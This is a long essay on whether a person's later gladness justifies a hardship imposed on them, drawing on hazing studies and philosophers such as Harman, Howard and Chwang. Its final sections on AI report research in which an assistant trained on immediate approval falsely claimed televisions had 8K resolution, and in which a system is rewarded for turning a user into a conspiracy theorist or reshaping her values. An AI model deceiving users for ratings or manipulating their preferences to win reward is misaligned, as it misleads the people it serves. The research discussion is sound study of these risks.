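Hazing is humiliating or dangerous treatment that a group inflicts on newcomers. For *Hazing in View* (2008), Elizabeth Allan and Mary Madden surveyed 11,482 students at 53 American colleges. Of those who belonged to a club, team or society, 55% had experienced something that met the researchers' definition of hazing, though most of them did not call it that. Among those who had been hazed, 31% said it made them feel more like part of the group and 22% said it gave them a sense of accomplishment. Students mentioned good effects more often than bad ones, but both figures are well below half, and the survey missed students who had left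 college because of hazing.

Although the students reported feeling closer, two studies found little evidence that hazing unites groups. In *The Relationship Between Hazing and Team Cohesion* (2007), Judy Van Raalte and others found that college athletes who reported more hazing said their team worked together less well. In *Does Hazing Actually Increase Group Solidarity?* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed newcomers through months of induction at an American fraternity and found little sign that harsher treatment brought them closer to the group.

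Lodewijkx and Syroit tested Aronson and Mills's theory in Dutch student organisations, where initiations last three or four weeks. They compared newcomers to two organisations, one with a severe initiation and the other with a milder one. Their research has not supported the theory. In one of their studies, newcomers who found the initiation harsher liked the group less, apparently because the initiation had left them lonely and miserable.

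A student who says that hazing made her feel she belonged may still be right about her own case. But she probably also met her closest friends that month, and may credit the hazing with a sense of belonging that came from them. She can't compare that month with one spent hiking and cooking with the same people.

### Telling earned gladness from manufactured gladness

People can be sincerely glad of something that didn't benefit them. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes how people act, invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adopt them as their own. Marta may have told herself in the spring that she loved kitchens, to make being in one bearable, and have loved them ever since. Her enjoyment is real, but another girl can't infer from it that the college is good.

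One sign that people have talked themselves into being glad is that the gladness comes before any benefit could have caused it. If trainees start to praise the college in the week their parents refuse to sign the form, before they have learned anything, the teaching can't be the reason. Later gladness is harder to interpret. It may reflect benefits that took years to appear, but over those same years bad feelings fade and people improve their stories as they retell them.

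People's gladness is also suspect if they are just as glad when the hardship could not have benefited them. Aronson and Mills could tell that the women's liking for the discussion was produced by self-justification because they had made the discussion worthless on purpose. Researchers can't usually arrange this in ordinary life, but they could compare a catering college that trains people well with an equally harsh one that trains them badly. If former trainees of both were equally glad, their gladness would not be evidence of how good the training was.

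Outside measures are the most useful check on whether people have improved as much as they remember. Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to take a study skills course or stay on a waiting list (*Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, 1984). The course did not improve students' grades, but those who took it thought they had improved, partly because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students on the waiting list did not show this change in memory.

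Grades don't measure everything a course can do for someone, and a hardship may leave a person with friendships or self-respect that no outsider would record. But when people claim a particular improvement, someone can often check it. If Marta remembers that she could barely boil an egg at seventeen, her school reports or her mother's account might show that she was more capable than that.

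## Whether later gladness is a reason to impose a hardship

Suppose Marta's story is true. She did learn to run a kitchen at the college, she remembers the year accurately, and at thirty she prefers it to the year she would have had near home. Her parents may feel that this proves them right. Another couple, whose daughter wants to leave the same college, may make her stay because they expect her to be glad later. Both couples treat gladness as a justification, but several philosophers think that even sincere and reasonable gladness justifies much less than it seems to.

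### Writing a paper, having a baby

People often decide what to do for themselves by considering whether they will be glad of it later. Harman describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should, which seems to be good reasoning.

She then applies the same reasoning to other choices. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they refuse it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man whose friendships and character have been greatly shaped by his deafness. They will love that man and be glad he didn't become someone else. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. Having one now would damage her education, and she would be a better mother later, but she will love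 the child and won't wish she had waited. Another person is considering joining the army reserves in peacetime. She rather likes being lazy and challenging authority, but she knows that training would teach her to value toughness and obedience, so she would be glad she had joined.

Harman thinks the girl should clearly wait and, more controversially, that Stevie's parents should choose the implant. Many people would find the argument for joining the army convincing, but she thinks it fails in the same way. All of these people are right about how they will feel. Harman has already excluded cases where the gladness would be unreasonable, as when a person takes a drug that makes her delighted with terrible decisions, or would come from misleading evidence.

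### Why a reasonable preference can come too late

A person who reasons from later gladness to a present choice needs a principle that connects them. Harman suggests one that she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later prefer it, that this preference will be reasonable, and that by then she won't be worse informed or a worse judge of what matters.

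A similar principle about beliefs is quite plausible. If a woman knows that tomorrow's X-ray will give her good reason to believe her wrist is broken, she may as well believe it today. She can treat her future self as an expert, because beliefs are always meant to be true and whether her wrist is broken won't change overnight.

What a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, so it can change. At twenty, the young mother may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, yet still reasonably prefer to have had this one. At fourteen she had no child to love, so she had no such reason to prefer becoming a mother, even though she could foresee that she would later be glad she had. Harman therefore concludes that Reflection for Desires is false.

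A critic could say that love has distorted the mother's judgement, and that anyone who can see that another outcome would have been better ought to prefer it. Parents would then have to wish they had had different children whenever that would have made their own lives happier, which is hard to believe. The critic also has trouble saying that waiting would have been better for everyone, since the child the mother loves would never have existed.

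Stevie would exist with or without the implant. If Harman is right that deafness is worse for him, his parents can reasonably be glad of an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. Howard doesn't accept that his life would be worse without the implant. A reader who agrees with her can reject this stronger conclusion, but the fourteen-year-old's case still refutes the principle.

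The same reasoning applies to hardship. Harman says it can be unreasonable to want a terrible experience later this year, even if it will be reasonable afterwards to prefer that it happened. By then the experience has shaped the person, and she may not identify with who she would have been without it. But attachment to a person doesn't require anyone to be glad of everything that shaped her. A father can love his daughter and still wish she had never gone through an ordeal that partly formed her character.

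Hardships may also look better afterwards just because they are over. Harman discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a patient wakes and can't remember whether she had a very painful operation the day before or will have a less painful one later that day. She hopes she has already had the more painful one, although a few days earlier she would have chosen the less painful one. Parfit thought people would be better off without this bias towards the future, but Harman argues that it need not be irrational.

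Giving past misery less weight could make Marta glad of a hardship that did her more harm than good. Suppose the year's misery counted for 20 to her beforehand, and the skill she gained is worth 12. If she gives past misery a quarter of the weight, it now counts for only 5 against the skill's 12, and she is glad. Her parents had to decide before the year began, when the misery still counted for the full 20.

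### Wallace on affirming one's life

Wallace argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that someone who affirms a thing unconditionally must also affirm whatever was necessary for it. To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer that it had not been otherwise. If the young mother unconditionally affirms her daughter's existence, and the girl could not have existed unless her mother conceived at fourteen, then the mother can't also wish, all things considered, that she had waited. She can still think that she made a bad decision.

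Likewise, if Marta affirms her marriage unconditionally and could only have met her husband at the college, she has to affirm having stayed there. She doesn't have to affirm damaging her wrist, because she could have met him without the injury.

The commitment can extend to terrible events. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp would not exist without the war that drove them there, so if she affirms her life unconditionally, it seems she must also affirm the war. Wallace thinks many comfortable people are in a similar position, because the work and relationships that give their lives meaning depend on unjust social arrangements. They can't help affirming their lives, although the conditions that made those lives possible don't deserve to be affirmed. He regards this as a modest form of nihilism.

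One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that love of one's life has to be unconditional. The woman might value her life, given that she has it, without preferring a history that includes the war to one that doesn't. Harold Kushner took roughly this attitude to what he had gained through his son's death. And even if Wallace is right, the woman's commitment concerns a war that has already happened, so it gives nobody a reason to start another.

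### Glad whichever way it goes

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she may have a son in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy. She will then be glad she waited, because otherwise she would never have had him. So if later gladness showed what she should do, she should both have a baby now and wait, which is impossible. Similarly, in the Turnaway Study, most women came to accept what had happened whether or not they obtained the abortion.

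Suppose that of 100 trainees like Marta, 90 would later be glad if their parents made them stay and 95 would be glad if their parents let them leave. The parents can work out from these two figures how many trainees must fall into each group.

| Which outcome would the trainee be glad of? | Trainees out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Either staying or leaving | 85 to 90 |
| Only staying | 0 to 5 |
| Only leaving | 5 to 10 |
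| Neither | 0 to 5 |

At most five trainees would be glad only if they stayed, because only five would not be glad to have left. Those who would be glad only if they left outnumber them by five, whatever the exact numbers. Most of the 100 would be glad whatever their parents did, so their gladness is no guide to what the parents should do.

Even if the figures were reversed, with 95 glad to have stayed and 90 glad to have left, it would not follow that parents should make their children stay. A residential college might lead more classmates to marry each other, and so leave more people who can't wish the year hadn't happened, without making anyone's life better than it would have been with a different spouse.

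Comparing how glad people would be after each choice doesn't solve this problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely provide for them. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has another baby, she will find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with a sensible decision. She still shouldn't have a fifth child, even though she would be much more glad of having one than of stopping at four.

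People can choose wrongly even when they will be glad either way. The fourteen-year-old can, because her life will go much better if she waits, and she is old enough to see that. Comparing the two paths shows why it is a mistake to rely on being glad on only one of them, but doesn't by itself settle which is better.

### Telling someone else they will be glad

Howard asks what changes when a person chooses for someone else, as parents do. She is mainly interested in whether parents may treat their child in a certain way, rather than whether it is the best thing they could do. A deaf single mother who uses sign language at home might reasonably decide against an implant for her son even if she thought it would benefit him most.

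A young child's wishes can't settle whether parents should impose a hardship, but Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thinks the child's later view should limit what parents do. He calls their interference a "wager" that the child will eventually see that it was wise, and uses "future-oriented consent" to mean what the child will come to welcome. This limit has some appeal, particularly when people disagree about what is good for a child, because it requires parents to consider how things will look to the child as well as to themselves.

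But the child would have to approve of the decision itself, not only its outcome. In one of Howard's examples, a parent gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and wins four times the money. The child can happily accept the winnings and still think the parent should not have gambled.

Howard proposes a test that has parents consider both possible futures. If the child would reasonably be glad that they acted, and would reasonably have regretted their not acting, his future attitudes support acting. If Stevie would be glad either way, his attitudes don't settle the matter, and his parents have to decide on other grounds.

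Howard disagrees with Harman about how reliable later gladness usually is as a sign that a choice is right. Harman thinks it is normally a good sign, unless there is a special reason for doubt, such as attachment. Howard points out that someone could be equally glad whether they spent an evening working on a paper or seeing an old friend, even though neither choice need change their life or whom they love. She concludes that gladness about one option alone is never enough to show that it is the right choice.

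The case of the clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs is more one-sided than Stevie's. The father deliberately closed off most other lives to his son, and people can persuade themselves to like the only option they have left. The philosopher Jon Elster called such attitudes adaptive preferences. The father therefore has reason to distrust his son's future approval, even if he believes that clowning is the best profession. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, his son will reasonably be glad of that, and the father will have no comparable reason to distrust that gladness.

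Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably trust a deaf son's gladness more, because many of the obstacles deaf people face come from how society treats them, and she can believe that as many worthwhile lives are open to him as to a hearing son. Harman would disagree, since she thinks deafness itself limits people's possibilities in important ways.

Marta's parents would probably fail Howard's test. If they had signed the form, Marta would have trained at the local college, and there is little reason to think she would have spent her life wishing they had refused.

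The test can also be too strict. A woman who would have loved playing the violin may not regret that her parents never made her practise, because she doesn't know what she missed. Harman has a different worry about such tests. If people can reasonably be attached to the worse of two outcomes, perhaps they can also reasonably regret the better one. She hasn't found a clear case of this and leaves the question open.

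### Consent after the event

Some philosophers argue that a person's later approval can work as a kind of consent. Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, uses consent to explain when people may coerce others for their own good. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, she counts consent given afterwards, and even consent the person would give if asked or told something relevant. Her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), argues that consent in this broad sense is necessary to justify paternalism and usually sufficient, unless it results from missing information, a logical error, or preferences that someone "warped". On this view, Marta's approval at thirty could justify what her parents did when she was seventeen.

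Van De Veer objects that people keep their rights until they give them up, and he finds it mysterious how Marta, at thirty, could give up a right her parents had overridden when she was seventeen. He also points out that she might die before she could approve, so whether her parents acted rightly would depend on luck.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that ordinary consent has the same problem with luck. A surgeon may have excellent evidence that her patient agreed to an operation when in fact someone has tampered with the consent form. If we judge the surgeon by the evidence she had, we should judge Marta's parents by what they could reasonably expect. That is fair, but the parents need good evidence that Marta will approve later, whereas a surgeon can usually ask the patient beforehand.

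Tziporah Kasachkoff raises a different objection in *Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?* (1994), part of which Chwang quotes. She asks what to think if a person becomes grateful and later changes her mind again. Marta might be bitter at twenty-two, grateful at thirty, and bitter again at fifty, after years in kitchens have ruined her back. It would be odd if what her parents did was wrong, then right, and then wrong again as her feelings changed.

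Chwang replies that people also change their minds before an event, and that their latest answer isn't always the one to follow, since they may have been sober yesterday and be drunk today. But a surgeon with a calm, sober patient has an answer she can act on. Marta's parents would have to act before Marta gave any of the answers that were supposed to justify their decision, and she could later change any answer she gave.

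Chwang's more important reply is that gratitude is the wrong attitude to look for, because to consent to something is to not mind it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation. The passenger whom an airline's discrimination kept off a doomed plane could be glad of the discrimination and still demand compensation for it. Chwang himself once consented to something without being glad of it, when a student cited one of his drafts and only then asked permission. He had no wish for the citation but didn't mind it.

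If Chwang is right, subsequent consent does little to help someone justify a hardship by predicting gladness. Marta could say "I'm glad it happened" and still hold the year against her parents, so her gladness would not show that she consented. Her parents would instead have to predict that she will say she has no complaint.

Chwang's most convincing examples also involve people who had not refused anything. He mentions a case from John Stuart Mill in which an officer seizes a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, because there is no time to warn him. The man will presumably not mind once he learns about the bridge. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the officer doesn't need the man's later consent. If the man objects afterwards, stopping him again would be wrong, but stopping him the first time was right, provided nobody knew he would object. Marta's parents did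 know, because she told them in November that she wanted to leave.

A harsher example shows how much a refusal can matter. If a man has sex with women who refuse him, most people would call it rape, even if he had good evidence that they wouldn't mind afterwards and whatever they say later. Chwang accepts this but replies that sex needs special rules, since a woman's refusal at the time also outweighs consent she gave the day before. He contrasts this with backing out of a promise to sell some Beatles records, where a change of mind deserves less protection. That leaves open which other refusals deserve strong protection. Making a person live somewhere for eight months and work fourteen-hour days seems much more serious than holding someone to a sale of records.

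### When the treatment creates the approval

People who impose a hardship can sometimes produce the approval they predict. Howard takes an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient a treatment that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards she will sincerely approve of both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks this is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. The psychiatrist can explain her future gladness only by saying that the treatment will cause it. Teenagers who were spanked may likewise approve of spanking because they were spanked.

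The best reply is that every value a person holds has some cause, so having a cause can't by itself discredit a value. A girl whose parents make her take piano lessons may come to love music because of the lessons, and she can explain what she loves about it without mentioning her parents. Howard therefore asks whether the person can defend her approval with reasons of her own, or whether someone has implanted it. Chwang similarly distinguishes influences that work through a person's own reasoning from those, like brainwashing, that bypass it.

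Marta might say at thirty that she is glad because she can feed two hundred people without panicking and earns a good living from it. Anyone can check this, and she could have seen the point at seventeen. Another former trainee might say she is glad because the college taught her that people who can't take being shouted at are weak. The college gave her the standard she now uses to praise it. That doesn't prove her wrong, but she would need an argument that could persuade someone who had never been there.

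This reply shows that approval can be genuine even if the hardship caused it. It doesn't show that the hardship was justified, because the girl would probably have formed equally genuine values elsewhere. Davies argues in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* that some central objections to paternalism lose their force when a person's values are about to change significantly. It does seem less disrespectful to override a preference that will soon be gone. But if Marta's values would change differently at the residential college than at the local one, her parents would be choosing which of her possible future preferences to satisfy.

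### When later gladness does count

In Harman's paper-writing example, she should work on the paper tonight because that will make it better. She will be glad for the same reason, so her gladness is evidence of the improvement. Occasionally the gladness itself may be reason enough to act. Howard thinks that someone who would be glad to have sung at a karaoke night, and would regret not singing, has a good enough reason to sing, but she is risking only a few minutes of her own embarrassment.

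The clearest case for a parent imposing a hardship might be a nine-year-old who refuses a filling. If his parents insist, he will later be glad to have a healthy tooth, and if they give in, he will probably be in pain at twelve and wish they had insisted. He already dislikes toothache, so he can understand their reason without acquiring a new value or falling in love with anyone. However, his parents learn almost nothing from his future gladness that the dentist hasn't already told them.

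Later gladness is more useful evidence when people can't judge the benefit for themselves. Howard notes that nine out of ten deaf children have hearing parents, who don't know what it is like to grow up deaf. These parents can ask deaf adults who had an implant as children and others who didn't. Similarly, the parents of a trainee who wants to leave her college could talk to people who stayed and people who left. If 90% of those who stayed were glad, for reasons the trainee already cares about, but only 40% of similar people who left were glad, and most of the others wished someone had stopped them, her parents would have a real reason to think she should stay.

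They would still need to justify forcing her. Dworkin warns against extending the argument about children to adults by claiming to do what they would want if fully rational. He thinks rational people might agree in advance to some protection against dangerous and irreversible mistakes, as a kind of insurance. But he puts a heavy burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and says they must use a less restrictive way to achieve the same end if there is one, even at considerable expense.

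He wrote those rules for legislators, but they are also sensible for the parents of a girl who is almost an adult. If Marta could have gone back to the college the following autumn, leaving was reversible, and her parents could have asked her to wait until Christmas before deciding.

Marta's parents would have had a better case if she had foreseen the trouble. Dworkin recalls Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begged to be released. If Marta had told her parents in August that she would probably want to quit in November and that they mustn't let her, they could have refused to sign the form because she had asked them to, without guessing what she would think at thirty.

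## What an AI's prediction of later gladness would justify

Marta's parents had to guess whether she would one day be glad to have stayed at the college. Suppose they had asked an AI system that had read her messages, diary and school reports, and it had predicted that she would be glad. How much weight that prediction deserves depends on how often such predictions are right and what people do with them.

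### How well AI systems predict people's answers

Most of the research tests whether a language model can predict how a particular person will answer a survey. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said and had it predict that person's other answers to the General Social Survey. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

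Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A model given only someone's demographic details did hardly better, at 60.4%, but given the interview and survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the 72.8% figure is about two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of the most common answer to people's own consistency.

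But in five economic games with money at stake, such as one where people decided how much to share with a stranger, knowing more about people did not improve its predictions. Guessing that everyone would make the average choice worked about as well.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (*Twin-2K-500*, 2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions so that researchers could build "digital twins", language models set up to imitate particular individuals. The first twins predicted answers they had not seen with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins'.

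These results were much less impressive. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20. Peng and colleagues also scored how close each twin's answers were to the person's, with 1 as a perfect score. The twins, which were given each person's answers to 500 questions, averaged 0.748, barely above the 0.746 for models given only demographic details. Models given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

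The twins were better at ranking people. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Models using only demographics might predict 3 for both, while the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly. Marta's parents could learn from such a predictor that she is more likely to be glad than her classmate, but not whether either is likely to be glad.

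Park and colleagues may have done better because of the newer model, the interviews or the questions. The General Social Survey is decades old, so models may have met its questions and typical results in training, whereas Peng and colleagues mostly used new material. A newer model alone may not be enough, since Peng and colleagues found only modest performance with several others, including Gemini 3 Pro. (Park and two of his co-authors have also founded a company that develops such simulations, though they collected the data before that.)

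Predicting a group is a separate problem from predicting its members. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) uses the Twin-2K-500 data to work out when digital twins could replace some human answers in an experiment. The number of answers they could replace depends on how closely each twin tracks its own person, so getting the average effect right is not enough. Similarly, a model could correctly predict that 60% of trainees will be glad without being able to identify which ones.

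None of these researchers had a model predict whether someone would come to be glad of a hardship, which would probably be harder. The twins' answers matched people's less well on questions where one answer sounds better than another, and seemed to skew towards the better-sounding one. "I'm glad it happened" often sounds good, so a twin might predict gladness too often. The interviews also contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring about four in ten. But Marta can't tell an interviewer at seventeen what she will think at thirty, which depends partly on people she hasn't met.

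### Predicting how lives turn out

Researchers have tried to predict events years ahead, with poor results. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used thousands of facts about American families, collected between a child's birth and ninth year, to predict how the family would be doing when the child was fifteen. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports that the best predictions explained only about a fifth of the differences between families in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in other outcomes, such as eviction. These predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four facts about each family.

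The challenge predates today's language models, so it doesn't show what they could do with the same data. But no model can use information that nobody collected or that did not yet exist. In November, for example, nobody could have known that Marta would hurt her wrist in the spring. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), and concluded that many life outcomes will remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

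### Why the base rate matters

Suppose someone built a good predictor of gladness. It flags 80% of the people who would later be glad of a hardship (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 80% of those who would not (its specificity). How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, the share of the whole group who would be glad.

If 60 of every 100 people would be glad, the predictor flags 48 of them. It also flags 8 of the other 40. Of its 56 flags, 48 are right, or 86%. If only 20 of every 100 would be glad, it flags 16 of them and 16 of the other 80, so a flag is right only half the time. In general,

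share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Even 80% sensitivity and specificity may be optimistic. If half of a group would later be glad and the predictor flagged half of the group, a correlation of 0.20 between the flags and the actual outcomes would mean that both were only 60%.

| Share who would be glad | Flags that are right, at 80% sensitivity and specificity | Flags that are right, at 60% |
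|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% |

If 60% of people are glad, a flag from the weaker predictor raises Marta's chance of being glad from 60% to 69%, so her parents would learn very little about her in particular.

For most hardships nobody knows the base rate, and follow-up studies can easily overstate it. In the earlier example of the catering college, 49% of the trainees were glad, but a follow-up study that missed the trainees who were harmed most put the figure at 70%. A developer who relied on that study would expect the 80% predictor's flags to be right 90% of the time, but they would be right only 79% of the time. Even the 79% figure assumes that the predictor does as well with the trainees the study missed as with the others, although it could never have learned from them.

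### Who pays for the mistakes

Suppose 100 trainees ask to leave, 60 of whom would later be glad they had stayed, and the college uses the 80% predictor to decide whom to release. The college keeps the 56 who are predicted to be glad, but 8 of them go through the year and are never glad of it. Of the 44 it releases, 12 would have been glad they had stayed.

The trainees bear the consequences of both kinds of mistake, and the college and the predictor's developer bear none. But the 12 go home to the life they asked for, where many may be content, while the eight lose a year they had asked to be spared, and perhaps their health.

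The college would find it hard to learn any of this. If it asks the 56 how they feel and they all answer, it will hear that 48 are glad. But the 12 can't describe a year they didn't have, and the college can't find out how many of the 48 would have been just as glad to have left. After ten years it might have many grateful letters and still not know whether the policy had helped anyone.

It could learn more by releasing some of the flagged trainees at random and following both groups for years. This would be easier to defend than keeping people at random, because everyone released had asked to go.

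A prediction can also help make itself true. If a system that Marta trusts tells her every week that she will be glad, she may well say at the end that she is. The system's record then improves, even if her year was no better.

### Training an assistant on hindsight

Developers could use people's later approval to train an assistant as well as to make predictions. They already train assistants on more immediate approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. These raters usually judge advice before they know how it turned out, so an assistant can earn good ratings by raising false hopes.

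In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the customer's rating of a shopping assistant to after the outcome. In their main test, a customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from, but only the assistant can see the televisions' features. The customer asks about them and then buys one or none. During training, a language model played the customer. It rated the assistant straight after deciding under the standard method, but under the new one it first learned from a simulated outcome whether the television met the requirement.

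The researchers scored how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

As training with the standard method continued, customers' ratings rose while their real results fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

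Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two assistants.

| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers chose to keep or return the product) | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. The method works because a false claim can raise the customer's hopes but can't change the simulated television. The simulation may sometimes be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by misleading people about the product as long as what it says doesn't affect the simulation.

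This improves on immediate approval, and an assistant trained this way might give Marta a more honest account of the college before she enrols. But the shopper wants 8K both before and after she buys, and in hindsight she only learns a fact she was missing. When Marta looks back at thirty, she knows more, but she also has different values and a husband she can't wish she had never married. The method treats people's preferences as fixed, so it doesn't address whether an assistant should try to satisfy her preferences in November or those she has at thirty.

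### Rewarding a system for changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when preferences do change. They represent everything that affects a person's judgements, including her beliefs and emotions, as a rule for scoring what the system does. The system's actions can change the rule. Training on later approval then means scoring every step by the rule the person ends up with:

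later approval = F(step 1) + F(step 2) + … + F(last step)

Here F is the person's final scoring rule. A system can increase the total by taking better steps, but also by changing F.

In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this and scores it at −100, but as a believer he would score it at +100. If training rewards the system for Bob's final approval, the best policy is to convert him, even if the system has only one step, because he will judge the result as a believer. Scoring each step by what Bob thinks at the time only delays the problem. Three steps of conspiracy material then score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so training again rewards converting him.

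This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an assistant accompanies Marta through the year and is rewarded according to the score out of 10 she gives the year when she is thirty. It could raise her score from 4 to 8 by finding her better teaching, or by helping her, week after week, to tell the story of the year as what made her who she is. Both would earn the same reward, and the storytelling is probably easier. The assistant might even get a higher reward if she had no way out, since people tend to accept what they can't change.

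Teachers and therapists also change people's values, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues agree that some influence is desirable, and note that their conspiracy example would look quite different if the same numbers came with another story. We therefore can't tell education from indoctrination by the numbers alone. They compare eight objectives that a developer might choose and find serious faults in all of them. For example, a system that serves only the preferences a person started with may hold her to opinions she would have outgrown.

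The most cautious proposal from Carroll and colleagues, "unambiguous desirability", allows a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. No imposed hardship could pass this test, because the person's preferences at the time count against it. Marta's objection at seventeen would rule out the hardship even if she were glad of it at thirty. The researchers accept that the test may be too strict, because sometimes only inaction will pass.

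### What developers tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells the models to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It also tells them to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so, but should then try to fix it her way.

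The document also treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, unless she has said that she does. OpenAI describes its own guidance, the Model Spec, in similar terms. It wants its models to "empower users to make their own best decisions" and to give critical feedback when appropriate, but not to steer people with an agenda.

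Under either approach, an assistant that expected Marta to be glad she stayed could tell her so, but should still help her apply to the local college. Endorsing something on reflection also differs from being glad of it later. Marta can reflect in November, with better information and the values she already has, whereas her gladness at thirty may depend on values she developed because of that year.

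Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

### Tutors that give hints instead of answers

A more practical version of the problem arises in schools, where a student who asks for an answer may learn more without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant that used GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

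The students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those with textbooks, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the students with textbooks.

Withholding the answers therefore prevented most of the harm, but the students still learned no more than they would have with a textbook. The trial used a model from 2023, and newer tutors may do better. More recent evidence also suggests that unrestricted help is a problem. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, not yet peer reviewed, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking they would learn from.

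The reported results concern practice and test scores, not whether students were glad of the limits. They support limiting help when the point of an exercise is to learn, but give no reason to withhold an answer from a shopkeeper who just wants her accounts to add up.

### Telling people, and offering them something hard

Telling someone about a prediction needs the least justification, provided the account is honest. If an assistant tells Marta that most people are later glad they stayed, it is nudging her. It would do better to say that of 100 trainees who stayed, 49 were glad, 21 were not and researchers couldn't find the other 30, and to add how the trainees who left feel about having left. It should also tell her why people were glad, since it matters to her decision if they learned a skill she wants, but not if they met their husbands there.

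The assistant can also help Marta predict how long she will be miserable, which she may be overestimating. She could check her prediction against monthly reports that other trainees made during their training, without anyone telling her what to prefer.

An assistant can also offer something difficult that the person is free to refuse, such as a hint before the answer or a trial month working in a good kitchen. A wrong prediction does little harm here, because the person can stop. If they carry on when they could stop, that is better evidence of the experience's value to them than any prediction, as it was for the London commuters who kept their new routes. Even a predictor whose flags are right 69% of the time could help the assistant choose what to offer.

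The person must really be free to say no, though. An assistant that repeats the offer every morning, or insists on giving three more hints before the answer, is imposing the difficulty.

### Holding someone to an earlier request

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. They don't think it is obvious which of the two instructions the assistant should follow.

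An assistant that refused would be following Alice's earlier request, as Odysseus's men followed his, rather than acting on a forecast of how she will feel tomorrow. If she had never made that request, even 90% confidence that she would be glad to have skipped the burger would not justify blocking her dinner.

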